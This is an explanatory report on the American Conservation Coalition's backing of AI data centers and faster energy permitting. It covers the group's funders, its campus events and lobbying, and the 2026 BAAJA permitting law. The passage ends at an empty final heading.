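# The American Conservation Coalition's support for AI data centers: its backers, its critics and the 2026 permitting law

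## The group, the data center dispute and the permitting bill

The American Conservation Coalition (ACC) is a conservative environmental nonprofit in the United States with roughly 150,000 members and chapters on college campuses. On 13 November 2026, DeSmog, a news site that covers the fossil fuel industry and its influence on climate policy, published Miranda Green's investigation of the group, *How a Republican Conservation Group Became a Data Center Booster* (2026). Green reported that over the previous year the ACC had come out in favor of data centers and had worked with AI and gas companies, including some of its funders, to influence policymakers. She also found that the ACC and its sister organization, ACC Action, had lobbied for two federal bills that would make data centers easier to build. The main one, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA), was still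 before the Senate when the article appeared. President Trump signed it on 3 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

Most environmental organizations opposed the bill. The Sierra Club and the National Wildlife Federation were strongly against it, according to ABC News' *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections* (2026).

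### Who the ACC are

Benji Backer had the idea for the American Conservation Coalition (ACC) in an entrepreneurship class at the University of Washington, after the 2016 presidential election. At first he meant only to start a blog about conservative approaches to the environment. Green dates the group's launch to 2018, but the group's own posts date it to 2017. On 26 July 2018 it celebrated its "founding one year ago today", and it marked its third birthday on 26 July 2020 (American Conservation Coalition, 2020). Green's article links to the first of these posts, so 2018 may be a slip. It may also reflect the group's student arm, ACC Campus, which came after the parent organization and was reporting a grant in 2018, according to InfluenceWatch, a nonprofit database run by the conservative Capital Research Center.

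Green sums up the early pitch as environmental solutions without big government. The anniversary post gives a more personal account. Its writer, a young conservative who had joined in November 2017, felt that Republicans were hostile to the environment and that the left offered only "big government, anti-growth solutions". The ACC was for people stuck between the two. After a year it had a team of 36 people in 20 states and chapters on 46 campuses, and 38 of the 50 state College Republican chairs had signed on to its Clean Energy Coalition. Members ran petition drives on local flooding and salmon conservation. They were also already lobbying Congress, and met 34 of its members during one week that June.

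The ACC's backers have drawn suspicion before. InfluenceWatch calls the group "nominally right-leaning" and points to its financial and advisory ties with left-wing environmental groups. It also notes that the ACC proposed a tax on carbon dioxide emissions in September 2017 and later dropped it from its platform. Critics on the right complained in those years that the ACC was too close to the environmental movement, which is nearly the opposite of DeSmog's complaint.

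The American Conservation Coalition now lists six principles on its website, among them localism ("Conservation starts locally") and capitalism, by which it means property rights, competitive markets and trade. These two principles conflict when a company wants to build something that its neighbors do not want. On the same page, the group traces a Republican line of conservation from Ulysses Grant, who established Yellowstone, to Richard Nixon, who created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970. On January 1 of that year, Nixon also signed the National Environmental Policy Act, one of the main laws that BAAJA amends.

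Backer stepped down as president in 2023 and as executive chairman in July 2025, when he left to concentrate on a new venture, Nature Is Nonpartisan. He kept his seat on the board, according to the American Conservation Coalition's *Benji Backer Steps Down as Executive Chairman of ACC's Board* (2025). Danielle Franz, a founding member, is chief executive, and Christopher Barnard is president. The events and lobbying that Green describes took place in 2025 and 2026, when Franz and Barnard were running the group.

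The ACC and ACC Action are legally separate organizations with different limits on lobbying. The ACC is a 501(c)(3), the tax code's category for charities. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but it must keep lobbying to a limited share of its work and stay out of election campaigns. ACC Action's *Building The Future Today* describes ACC Action as a 501(c)(4), the category for "social welfare" groups. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no charitable deduction, but the organization may lobby for its cause without limit and may do some campaigning as long as that is not its main activity. Neither kind of organization generally has to publish its donors' names.

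Franz heads both, and both use the ACC name, so they look like one group to outsiders. The labels have also changed over the years. An older self-description on Vote Smart, a site that collects information on politicians and interest groups, lists the ACC itself as the 501(c)(4). The charity was then called ACC Campus. It later took the name The Conservation Coalition because, the American Conservation Coalition explained, many of its activists were no longer students or were not students yet. Old and new financial figures for the group may therefore belong to different organizations.

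### What a data center needs before it can open

An AI data center is a building or group of buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to train AI models and run them for users. The chips operate day and night and turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site needs a lot of cooling, often with water.

The electricity is what sets these buildings apart from an ordinary warehouse or office park. An average American home uses around 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which comes to about 1.2 kilowatts at any given moment. A town of 10,000 homes therefore draws about 12 megawatts for its households. A data center running at 100 megawatts, which is large but no longer exceptional, draws as much as some 80,000 homes, or the households of a city of about 200,000 people. The biggest campuses that companies are now planning would need a gigawatt or more, ten times as much again.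 (These are averages. Household demand swings through the day, and a data center does not always run at its full rating.)

Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to boost data centers*, calls power the biggest roadblock to getting AI infrastructure running. A developer can generally either connect to the grid or use an on-site gas plant that supplies the data center directly. Connecting to the grid may depend on new transmission lines, which carry high-voltage electricity over long distances. Blum notes that wind and solar farms especially rely on these lines because the windiest and sunniest places tend to be far from cities. The industry calls on-site generation "behind-the-meter" because the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter. Many hyperscalers, the companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that run very large data centers, favor gas-fired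 plants.

Permitting means the government approvals that all this requires before construction. Local governments decide on zoning and building permits. States usually issue the air permits for gas turbines and backup generators, often control water withdrawals, and regulate the utilities that would supply the site. Many data centers need few or no other approvals. The vast majority are on private land, as Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026) point out in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*, so developers need authorization from state and local authorities, not from federal agencies.

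Federal review applies only where a project has a federal nexus, meaning that it needs a federal permit, uses federal land or takes federal money, and even then the review may be limited. Groetzinger (2026) reports in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that the Bureau of Land Management approved the first AI data center on American public lands in June 2026. Groetzinger, who writes for the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation advocacy group, objects that the bureau only amended an existing right-of-way, without a public comment period or a new environmental review.

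On private land, the usual trigger is a plan to fill a wetland or stream, which may require a federal permit under the Clean Water Act. That trigger has weakened too. A court ruling narrowed the waters that the Act covers, and dozens of new data centers have since been able to skip the permit, which *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) describes as a slow part of the process.

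When a project has a federal nexus, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) normally applies. It requires federal agencies to study the project's environmental effects and give the public a chance to comment before they approve it. Smaller cases get an environmental assessment. Projects with significant effects get a full environmental impact statement, which is the document critics of the system have in mind. Recent statements averaged about 1,700 pages and took 4.2 years, according to White House Council of Economic Advisers figures cited in EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The White House was campaigning for the bill at the time, though the two sides' disagreement is not really about long reviews.

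NEPA does not forbid anything, so an agency that has properly studied a harm can still approve the project that causes it. Opponents who sue under NEPA therefore have to argue that the study was inadequate, and if they win, they usually get a new study and the delay that comes with it. This looks like obstruction by paperwork to developers, but it may be the only federal way for a community near the site to challenge the project.

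Section 401 of the Clean Water Act gives states and tribes a stronger tool. If a project needs a federal permit and may discharge into their waters, they can attach conditions to the permit or block it. New York used this power in 2016 against the Constitution gas pipeline.

Most of these federal rules affect data centers indirectly. A server hall on private farmland with its own gas plant may not involve a federal agency at all, but the interstate pipeline that supplies the gas plant does, and so does a transmission line across federal land. This is how BAAJA can be, as Blum puts it, "very much a data center bill" although data centers are not the main subject of its text.

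Much of the public fight therefore takes place at zoning hearings and in state capitals. Residents object to noise, heat, water use, pollution and the effect on their electricity bills. Liu and colleagues cite a count by Data Center Watch, a monitoring project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, of at least 106 data centers blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of 2026, representing about $198 billion in planned investment. The count combines blocked projects with delayed ones, which are very different outcomes, but it shows that federal paperwork is far from the only obstacle developers face.

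### How the bill became law

BAAJA was introduced by the four senators who lead the chamber's energy and environment committees: Republicans Mike Lee of Utah and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia, and Democrats Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island. They published the text on 30 September 2026, alongside the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's announcement, *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*. The bill became law nine weeks later.

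| Date (2026) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | The four sponsors publish the text | – |
| 9 November | Senate votes to advance the bill | 73–25 |
| 16 November | Senate votes again to end debate | 70–27 |
| 19 November | Senate passes the bill | 62–33 |
| 1 December | House approves the Senate's version | 249–176 |
| 3 December | President Trump signs it | – |

The sponsors left the votes for the lame-duck session after the midterm elections. In ABC News' *Senate reaches bipartisan deal on permitting bill to speed approvals* (2026), Brad Campbell, president of the Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental advocacy group, called this schedule "indefensible" because it left no room for public input. The Democrats' victory in November made it more urgent to pass the bill before January. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader and likely next speaker, had already criticized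 the bill, and Blum reports that any version of it looked less likely to pass once his party took control.

The number of senators voting yes fell from 73 to 62 as the bill advanced. This doesn't necessarily mean that the bill lost support, since the first two votes were on cloture, the procedure for ending debate. Johansson (2026), in *Senate Permitting Bill*, rightly warns against treating those votes as endorsements of the bill's contents, because a senator can want a bill to reach the floor and still dislike it.

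Oregon's two Democratic senators, Jeff Merkley and Ron Wyden, delayed the final vote on the bill to press for amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands. Republicans blocked the effort, and the bill passed without any amendments from rank-and-file members, according to ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026). Merkley said the sponsors had broken a promise of an open process. Fifteen Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, voted for the bill, and two Republicans, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Mike Rounds of South Dakota, voted against it.

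The permitting law began as S. 5653, but the Senate put its text into H.R. 2347, a House bill that Representative Lloyd Smucker, a Pennsylvania Republican, had introduced in March 2025, as LegiList's *HR 2347* (2025) shows. This common maneuver let the House complete passage with a single vote on the Senate's text. Smucker's bill, the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act, was unrelated to energy, and its tax provision remains in a separate division at the end of the law. In the House, 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and one independent voted for the law, while most Democrats voted against it.

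Trump wavered on the bill. The day before the first Senate vote, he urged senators on social media to support it. The next day, when reporters told him that it covered wind power, he replied that it had not been "fully negotiated" and that he would not approve wind turbines. He signed it less than four weeks later.

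## What the investigation found about money, events and lobbying

Green's article is the main public source on the ACC's corporate backers. DeSmog, which published it, takes a side in the data center dispute. James Hoggan, a Canadian public relations executive, started the site in 2006 to expose publicity campaigns against climate science. The article belongs to a series called Tech vs. Climate, which DeSmog's *Big Tech Joins Big Oil in Ruining Summer* (2026) describes as coverage of Big Tech's "broken climate pledges" and of community opposition to data centers. This background probably affects which facts Green looks for and how she describes them, but it doesn't make them wrong. Readers can check many of them against tax returns, event announcements and the rules on lobbying disclosure.

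Green's central word, "partnering", covers three kinds of contact between the ACC and AI or energy companies: donations, joint appearances at events, and lobbying for the same changes in the law. The ACC's public filings, event pages and letters contain no contract with an AI company and no plan for a joint lobbying campaign. Its closest documented partner is the Hamm Institute for American Energy, a center at Oklahoma State University that co-hosts the ACC's campus tour.

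### The donors

Green reports that Amazon, Anthropic, ExxonMobil and Continental Resources have supported the ACC financially, as have right-leaning nonprofits and foundations. Anthropic makes the Claude AI models. Continental is an Oklahoma oil and gas producer whose chairman, Harold Hamm, created the Hamm Institute.

The group's public filings do not show how much each company gave, when, or for what. Both organizations file a yearly tax return, Form 990, but the public copy omits contributors' names. A charity such as the ACC must still report the names of its large donors to the Internal Revenue Service, but since 2020 a 501(c)(4) such as ACC Action has not had to. Companies may publish lists of their gifts, but no general rule requires it.

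The available returns show that the lobbying arm grew quickly. ACC Action (2025) reported revenue of $1,226,913 for 2024, nearly all of it from contributions, which was four times the $303,130 of the year before. It spent about half of the 2024 revenue, $611,087, and its net assets rose from $87,326 to $703,152. Those reserves could have more than covered the $300,000 of lobbying in 2025 that Green reports, so nobody can trace that spending to a particular donor from these figures.

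The charity is larger. It had raised over $5.1 million in 2024 by 19 December, its best year to date, according to the American Conservation Coalition's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The charity credited "more funding sources than ever" and said it had also directed some of its traditional funding to ACC Action and a political action committee, ACC PAC. The report thanks donors collectively and names no corporate donor.

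Foundation money is easier to follow, because foundations and other grantmaking nonprofits list their grants on their own tax returns. Grantable's *American Conservation Coalition Inc*, a profile compiled from those returns, counts 51 grants to the charity between 2020 and 2024, worth $6.4 million in all. These are the largest funders it names:

| Funder | Total | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $1,500,000 | 2023–2024 |
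| LL Green From Garbage | $900,000 | 2024 |
| Clean Future Forum | $500,000 | 2024 |
| Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors | $500,000 | 2023–2024 |

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, listed first in the table, manages charitable accounts for many individual and corporate donors, who recommend where their money goes. Its grants may therefore have come from tech wealth or from someone with no stake in data centers.

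InfluenceWatch reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave the ACC $215,000 in 2023 for a climate policy roundtable of young leaders from across the political spectrum. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation gave $100,000 for general operating costs the same year. Neither foundation is right-leaning, so Green's description of the ACC's nonprofit funders is incomplete at best for the years up to 2024. It may better fit other or more recent funders.

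All these figures stop at the end of 2024, but most of what Green describes happened in 2025 and 2026. Franz signed ACC Action's 2024 return on 29 October 2025, close to the extended deadline. With the same extension, the 2025 return would have been due in mid-November 2026, just after Green's article appeared. It would show whether income kept rising, but still not who provided it.

Readers therefore depend on Green's reporting for the four corporate gifts. In a statement to her, Karly Matthews, the ACC's vice president of communications, called permitting reform "a generational opportunity" to build clean, firm power such as nuclear and geothermal, along with transmission. She added that reform should not mean abandoning all environmental standards. Matthews was defending the policy, and her statement does not resolve the question of funding.

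### The Energy Freedom Tour

Green's claim that cabinet secretaries have headlined at least three "energy freedom" events since 2025 is the easiest to confirm. The American Conservation Coalition's *Energy Freedom Tour* page lists exactly three for fall 2025. The table also includes the tour's stop at Ohio State University in spring 2026.

| Date | Place | Main government guest | Companies taking part |
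|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | Cambridge, Massachusetts, with MIT students | Energy Secretary Chris Wright | GE Vernova |
| 10 October 2025 | Stanford University | Interior Secretary Doug Burgum | PG&E, Heron Power |
| 14 November 2025 | Texas A&M University | Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins | Devon Energy, Howard Energy, Entra1 |
| 15 April 2026 | Ohio State University | State Representative Tex Fischer | Ascent Resources, Google, American Electric Power, First Solar, Oklo |

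The tour was connected with AI from the start. The ACC announced it on 24 April 2025 at a conference in Oklahoma City called Powering AI, where Wright, Burgum, Rollins and Lee Zeldin, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), spoke. In *ACC Announces Energy Freedom Tour Alongside Cabinet Secretaries* (2025), the group promised to visit ten campuses and correct the "negative narrative" about energy that students were hearing. A photograph in the announcement shows Barnard, the ACC's president, with Hamm and three of the officials. According to Oklahoma State University, the conference's four presenting sponsors were Continental Resources, Devon Energy, the pipeline company ONEOK and a sponsor listed as GBS.

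Of the four companies that Green names as donors, Continental has the most visible connection to the tour. Its chairman created the institute that co-hosts the tour, and the company helped pay for the conference where the ACC announced it. Amazon's connection is looser. Amazon and the Hamm Institute both sponsored another energy conference, which DeSmog's *Amazon Sponsors AI Energy Summit Featuring Climate Deniers* (2025) covered, but this doesn't show that Amazon gave money to the ACC.

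The tour stops were partly careers fairs. The American Conservation Coalition's *Secretary Burgum Supports Energy Freedom With ACC at Stanford University* (2025) gives the goal as recruiting people to build and run the country's energy infrastructure, and points students to a job board called the Legacy Center. At the Cambridge launch, Wright talked with Ernest Moniz, energy secretary under President Obama, about building reliable energy systems "in an AI-driven economy". Oklahoma State University's *Energy Freedom Tour launches with Secretary of Energy, industry leaders and students* (2025) quotes the Hamm Institute's director, Ann Bluntzer Pullin, describing energy as a career that "powers AI, reduces energy poverty and improves quality of life". The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC & Hamm Institute Conclude 2025 Leg of Energy Freedom Tour* (2025) recounts that Rollins linked farming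 with energy dominance at Texas A&M before joining a panel with the head of Devon Energy.

Students at these events heard that AI needs much more power and that energy companies want to hire them. That message suits companies that build data centers or sell gas to them, but it is more general than support for a particular data center or bill. The ACC's releases about the Stanford and Texas A&M events do not mention permitting or name any sponsors, so it is unclear who paid for those two stops.

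The best evidence of AI and gas companies working with the ACC at the same event comes from Ohio State. The American Conservation Coalition's *ACC & Hamm Institute Kick Off 2026 Energy Freedom Tour* (2026) names Ascent Resources, a gas producer, as keynote sponsor and lists Google among the participants. The advertised speakers included Ascent's senior vice president for midstream and marketing and a Google employee who works on energy markets. Solar and nuclear companies also took part. Neither Ascent nor Google is among the four corporate donors Green names, and none of those four is among the companies in the table. The donors she names and the ACC's event partners are largely different companies, a distinction the word "partnering" tends to obscure.

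The ACC knew both secretaries before they had any power over federal energy policy. Wright spoke at the ACC's summit in 2023, when he was an oilfield services executive, and Burgum joined an ACC Action town hall in 2024, when he was governor of North Dakota. In its 2024 report, the ACC called both men "allies" and celebrated their nominations.

### Summits and policy papers

The ACC's gatherings in Washington were closer to lobbying than the campus tour was. In June 2025 it co-hosted the first Energy Imperatives Summit at Union Station with *American Affairs*, a policy journal, and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In a newsletter to members, the American Conservation Coalition (2025) said that Wright also spoke there, along with members of Congress and industry figures. The newsletter promoted an opinion article, *American Energy Dominance Is Imperative*, that Barnard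 had written with the two co-hosts.

Permitting reform was one of three main subjects at the second summit, in June 2026. The speakers included Emily Domenech, who runs the federal Permitting Council, and Katherine Scarlett, who chairs the White House Council on Environmental Quality, the office that oversees NEPA. The chief executives of the gas producers EQT and Devon Energy and the head of First Solar were also on the program, according to the American Conservation Coalition's *ACC Co-Hosts 2026 Energy Imperatives Summit* (2026). Members of Congress from both parties took part. The summit brought gas executives, legislators and permitting officials together about four months before the BAAJA text came out. There is no record of what they said to each other in private, and the announcement names no AI company.

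The ACC was already arranging meetings of this kind in 2024. That September it hosted a dinner for energy companies and members of Congress with the pollster Frank Luntz, which it described in its annual report under the heading "Bringing Congress and energy industry CEOs together under one roof". It also ran roundtables on permitting for congressional staff from both parties, and says these helped spur the Energy Permitting Reform Act, an earlier bill that did not pass.

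Green also points to "energy dominance" study guides and to frameworks for transmission reform aimed at policymakers. These are the group's own publications, so there is little doubt about what it was promoting. "American energy dominance" was one of the ACC's three campaigns for 2025, along with "unleash nuclear energy" and "let America build". Its annual report illustrated the plan with solar, minerals, nuclear, hydropower and natural gas. "American energy dominance" is also the Trump administration's slogan, and Burgum chairs the National Energy Dominance Council. In 2024, the ACC's online academy added a course called Natural Gas 101.

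In May 2025 the Hamm Institute, which an oil billionaire created, collected public comments for EPA head Zeldin on how the country should prepare for AI's energy demand. The ACC submitted formal recommendations, which it reported under the heading "Powering AI Responsibly" (American Conservation Coalition, 2025). This supports Green's claim that the ACC worked with the energy industry to influence policymakers, at least by showing that the ACC had a way to reach them. It doesn't show whether Zeldin acted on the advice. Publishing a guide or a recommendation also doesn't show whether a donor asked for it.

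### The $300,000 and the second bill

Green puts the two organizations' combined spending on lobbying for BAAJA and a second bill at $300,000. ACC Action is registered to lobby Congress on its own behalf, so it files a report every quarter. Each report gives its total spending on federal lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the bills and issues it worked on. The reports do not divide the total between bills, so they do not show how much was spent on BAAJA alone. The total generally excludes advertising and campus events.

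Quarterly reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends, so the latest ones available when Green's article came out covered only the period up to 30 September 2026, the day the sponsors published BAAJA. If her figure comes from those reports, nearly all the spending took place before the bill was public, while senators were still negotiating it. Reports covering the weeks when Congress voted are not due until 20 January 2027.

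The second bill is most likely the SPEED Act (H.R. 4776), an inference based on what the bill does and when Congress was considering it. The House passed this overhaul of NEPA in December 2025, and E&E News' *Who is lobbying Congress on permitting reform?* treats it as the starting point for the Senate's talks. ACC Action's *Legislative Priorities* page also endorses the Mining Regulatory Clarity Act, under the heading "Let America Build", but that bill concerns mining on public land and would help data centers only indirectly, if at all.

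By Washington standards, $300,000 is a small amount to spend on lobbying. Amazon disclosed more than $4 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Spotlight PA (2026), although that total covers everything the company lobbies on. More than 200 companies, associations and other bodies reported lobbying on permitting in the same three months, E&E News found, and Google had hired a firm during the year to help it with the negotiations. Green places the ACC "among those leading" the push for BAAJA, though spending alone would not put it there. Still, $300,000 is a large sum for ACC Action, about half of everything it spent in 2024.

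Amazon, Google and the ACC may all have wanted permitting reform without coordinating. Lobbying reports list the bills a group lobbied on and the chambers of Congress or agencies it contacted, but not what allies said to one another. Coordination is possible, and would be legal and ordinary, but the overlap documented so far consists of shared aims and, in some cases, money.

### The October letter

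ACC Action clearly supports BAAJA itself. On 27 October 2026, two weeks before the first Senate vote, Barnard signed a letter as ACC Action's president that urged the leaders of both parties in Congress to pass the bill "without delay". The letter, the Pacific Legal Foundation's *S.5653 Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) Coalition Letter* (2026), has signatures from 38 organizations, mostly free-market think tanks and conservative advocacy groups. Americans for Prosperity, the main political group in the Koch network, signed it, as did the National Taxpayers Union and the R Street Institute. Several other conservative groups that work on energy or the environment also signed, including ConservAmerica, ClearPath Action and Citizens for Responsible Energy Solutions.

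The letter praises the bill's 150-day deadline for lawsuits under NEPA and a rule that would let courts send a faulty review back to an agency without canceling the project's approval. It also supports limiting states' Section 401 decisions to water quality, changing how agencies consult on endangered species, and reforming transmission policy. According to the letter, developing and permitting a new American mine takes 29 years on average.

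The letter does not mention data centers or AI, and no AI, oil or gas company signed it. Readers who know only the letter would take ACC Action for one of many free-market groups that have long disliked slow permits. Barnard's organizations made the connection to AI at the Powering AI conference and in the ACC's June 2026 report on the environmental effects of data centers, which urged developers to invest in advanced nuclear, geothermal, and renewables with storage.

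## The group's case for data centers and faster permits

The ACC argues less about data centers themselves than about what has to exist before one can run. It takes their demand for power as a given and argues that the country can meet it cleanly only if power plants and transmission lines get permits faster. The ACC's comments to EPA head Lee Zeldin, its blog and its statement to DeSmog together make roughly this argument:

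1. Demand for electricity is rising quickly, and AI is one of the causes.
2. The United States needs the computing capacity and the power to run it, or China will pull ahead.
3. Slow federal reviews hold up clean projects as well as dirty ones.
4. Faster reviews, with environmental standards kept, would therefore bring more nuclear, geothermal, renewables with storage, and transmission.

People can already check the claims about demand and slow reviews against evidence. The claim about China combines a forecast with a judgment about what U.S. goals should be. The ACC and its critics disagree most about the conclusion, which is a prediction about what developers will build once permits come faster.

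### Rising demand and competition with China

In the comments it submitted for Zeldin in May 2025, the American Conservation Coalition (2025) cited a projection that electricity demand would grow by nearly 16% by 2029, partly because of AI and data centers, and said the grid must at least double by 2050. *Permitting reform is critical to meeting our AI moon shot*, from C3 News Magazine, an allied conservative publication on energy and climate, repeats Energy Secretary Chris Wright's estimate that the country will need 100 gigawatts of new "firm" capacity within five years, meaning plants that can run whenever customers need them. The magazine estimates that 100 gigawatts would supply about 72 million homes, or half of those in the country.

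These forecasts may be too high, because developers often ask several utilities about power for the same project, and adding up their requests can count one data center more than once. But demand is almost certainly rising. In *The Climate Coalition Is Threatening to Split Apart*, a podcast from the climate and energy news site Heatmap, host Robinson Meyer recalls thinking in 2024 that there were good reasons to doubt AI would become a major energy user. "How wrong I was," he says now. He cites the International Energy Agency's November 2026 outlook, which projects that computing's energy demand will double worldwide by 2030, with AI data centers responsible for 75% of the increase.

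The strategic claim is harder to assess. The American Conservation Coalition's *We Cannot Lead If We Cannot Build* (2025) contrasts China's plan for 150 nuclear plants by mid-century with the two that the United States has built in three decades. This is a poor illustration of slow permitting, because the two American reactors, at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, received their federal licenses in 2012 and opened about seven years late largely because of problems with construction and contractors. The ACC's point about minerals is more closely tied to AI. The group told Zeldin that China dominates the supply chains for the critical minerals that AI will need, and asked for faster permits for American mines and more research on recycling.

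A national need for more computing capacity wouldn't mean that every proposed data center is needed, or that a particular one belongs next to a particular town. The ACC's localism principle would seem to let the town decide whether to accept a data center nearby.

### Slow reviews and clean projects

In its October 2025 post, the American Conservation Coalition says the typical federal review of an energy project takes 4.5 years and costs more than $4 million. This is too broad because, according to R Street Institute's *BAAJA Blast Part 2* (2026), 4.5 years is the average for projects that need a full environmental impact statement, and most federal decisions do not need one. The ACC was more careful in May, when it gave an average of four years for projects "requiring high-level environmental review".

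R Street, a free-market think tank that signed the October letter alongside ACC Action, also reports that a quarter of full statements took more than six years and that 9.5% of projects waited more than ten years for approval. This variation may matter more to investors than the average does, because they can plan around a known four-year wait but not around one that might last two years or eleven. The figures come from a 2021 paper, published two years before Congress set deadlines for these reviews, so they may be somewhat out of date.

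R Street argues that a law meant to protect the environment is holding up many projects that would be good for it. By its count, 42% of the projects under consideration at the Department of Energy in 2021 were transmission lines or power plants that burn no fossil fuel. The share across the whole government is probably lower, because the Interior Department handles drilling on federal land and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission handles interstate gas pipelines.

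The ACC is right that opponents use review laws against clean projects, and some of those opponents are conservatives. The federal Bureau of Land Management planned to open more than 31 million acres in 11 western states to applications for large solar projects, while avoiding the environmental and social conflicts that often stop individual ones. Heatmap reported that the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, filed a protest against the plan's environmental review that amounted to "the contours of a lawsuit". Republican politicians and counties that would host the solar farms also filed protests.

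The ACC's complaint about lawsuits is weaker. It told Zeldin that agencies win about 80% of appeals, so the suits delay projects while doing little for the environment or public safety. But agencies still lose about one appeal in five, and the threat of a suit may be one reason they review projects carefully. The win rate doesn't measure that effect.

The ACC asked the administration to narrow what agencies must analyze under NEPA, clarify when a review is necessary and "dramatically" expand categorical exclusions. These exclusions cover routine kinds of projects that need neither an environmental assessment nor a full environmental impact statement. The ACC wanted one for grid projects on land already disturbed by construction or along existing routes. The September text of BAAJA included a similar exclusion for reconductoring, which means putting higher-capacity wires on an existing line.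 The ACC also recommended grid-enhancing technologies, such as sensors and controls that let operators send more power through existing lines. It says these can raise capacity by 20–40%. A conservation group can easily defend these proposals because they get more electricity out of land that already has power lines.

New long-distance transmission lines are more contentious. The ACC says approval alone can take a decade or more, and it wants to simplify the federal government's "backstop" authority to approve a line when a state will not. Liu and colleagues report that experts expect BAAJA to speed up the lines that data centers need. This is the best support so far for the ACC's prediction, at least for transmission.

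### What the ACC asks of developers

In its June 2026 report, quoted by Green, the ACC says data centers should "invest in affordable, reliable, and clean American power". In September it proposed a plan for data centers in rural areas. Bolt (2026) describes the plan as "market-driven" and "farmland-friendly" in *The American Conservation Coalition Just Offered a Realistic Path Forward*, an article for the conservative news site Townhall. The plan covers farmland preservation and brownfields, which are former industrial land that is or may be contaminated. Building on brownfields spares farmland, and old industrial sites sometimes still have a large grid connection, which can save a developer years.

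The ACC's advice on clean power is voluntary. Developers who follow it may get a better reception from neighbors, but the ACC has no rule against building an on-site gas plant instead. The group also has not asked the government to favor cleaner power when it speeds up permits. It told Zeldin that faster permitting should be "technology-neutral", meaning the same for every source of energy.

The ACC has also described its preferred energy mix differently to different audiences. In its May 2025 comments to Zeldin, a Trump official, it listed natural gas first among the sources to "unleash", ahead of geothermal, nuclear, batteries and renewables. It told him that renewables have "intermittency problems" but can supply cheap extra power quickly, including at the data center itself. In November 2026, its spokeswoman Karly Matthews mentioned nuclear and geothermal to DeSmog, but not gas. The two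 statements are compatible, since a group can support gas and still prefer nuclear, but reading only one would give the wrong idea of the ACC's position.

In the same comments, the ACC called energy efficiency a cost-effective way to manage demand from AI and proposed privatizing Energy Star, the federal label for efficient products. It estimated that this would save the government about $33 million a year and offered to introduce officials to private organizations prepared to lead the transition. Energy Star is best known for appliances and buildings. It also covers servers and other data center equipment, but privatizing it would not require data centers to use less power.

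The ACC's argument has a gap because BAAJA writes faster permits into law, for gas pipelines as well as transmission lines, while the clean power the ACC promises in return depends on what developers choose to build. The ACC could answer that the same rule may help some kinds of energy more than others, which is the main reason the clean-power industry supported the bill.

### Allies with other reasons

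Wind and solar farms need new transmission lines more than gas plants do, because developers can build gas plants next to data centers. If slow permits delay transmission lines most, a neutral law could still shift the market toward clean power. The American Clean Power Association, the trade group for wind, solar and storage companies, welcomed the bill's passage. "The arc of America's energy future bends toward clean power," its chief executive, Jason Grumet, told Fortune's Blum. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, opposed the bill as a whole but said it would "strongly support" the transmission section, according to Heatmap.

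Wind and solar companies had a second reason, which the ACC says less about. BAAJA makes it harder for an administration to cancel a permit it has already granted. The Trump administration had ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms that were fully permitted and under construction, so this protection mattered a lot to wind developers. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, made the general case while promoting a separate bill, the CERTAIN Act, arguing that without final decisions, "every permit becomes a bet on the next election" (Office of Rep. Scott Peters' *A Permit Should Mean Something*). Peters also named staffing shortages among the problems Congress still has to address. A tighter deadline will not improve a review that is slow because the agency has too few people to do it.

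More transmission does not always mean cleaner power, however, because a line's environmental value depends on the power plants that supply it. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, agrees that the country needs more infrastructure to move renewable energy. But she told Heatmap that Virginia's new lines for data centers were "delivering gas and coal from West Virginia" and the Ohio River Valley.

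The bill's supporters agreed far more about transmission than about gas. Grumet's members build wind, solar and storage, so for them the easier pipeline rules were a concession. R Street wants all kinds of generation to compete "on a level playing field", and it considers the bill's exclusion for upgrades to existing gas pipelines appropriate. Its main reservation was that the bill would charge data centers too much for using the grid. Business and labor groups cared less about the type of energy. Blum reports that they praised the bill for getting America building again, and pipelines and gas plants provide construction jobs just as wind farms do. Brendan Bechtel, who spoke for the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, called the bill "a turning point". He also runs Bechtel, one of the engineering firms that would build these projects. The ACC's position is closest to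 R Street's, but the ACC is more enthusiastic about nuclear and geothermal.

Some supporters argue that data centers' demand for power could help pass permitting reform, which may be the best reason for a conservation group to welcome them. Nick Loris of C3 Solutions, a conservative climate and energy group, told Heatmap that the "eco-right" sees the growth in demand as a "very real opportunity" to win reform for both transmission lines and pipelines. Jane Flegal, who worked on climate policy in the Biden White House, made a similar argument to Heatmap. She said earlier attempts at transmission reform failed partly because utilities and states opposed it while demand was flat or falling, but now there are "large, powerful customers with a lot of money and political power" who want the lines too.

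If Loris and Flegal are right, the ACC would have a reason to work with technology companies whether or not they fund it. The risk is that companies with that much political influence will also use it to get gas plants approved, if gas is the fastest power they can find.

### Should a conservation group defend the review laws?

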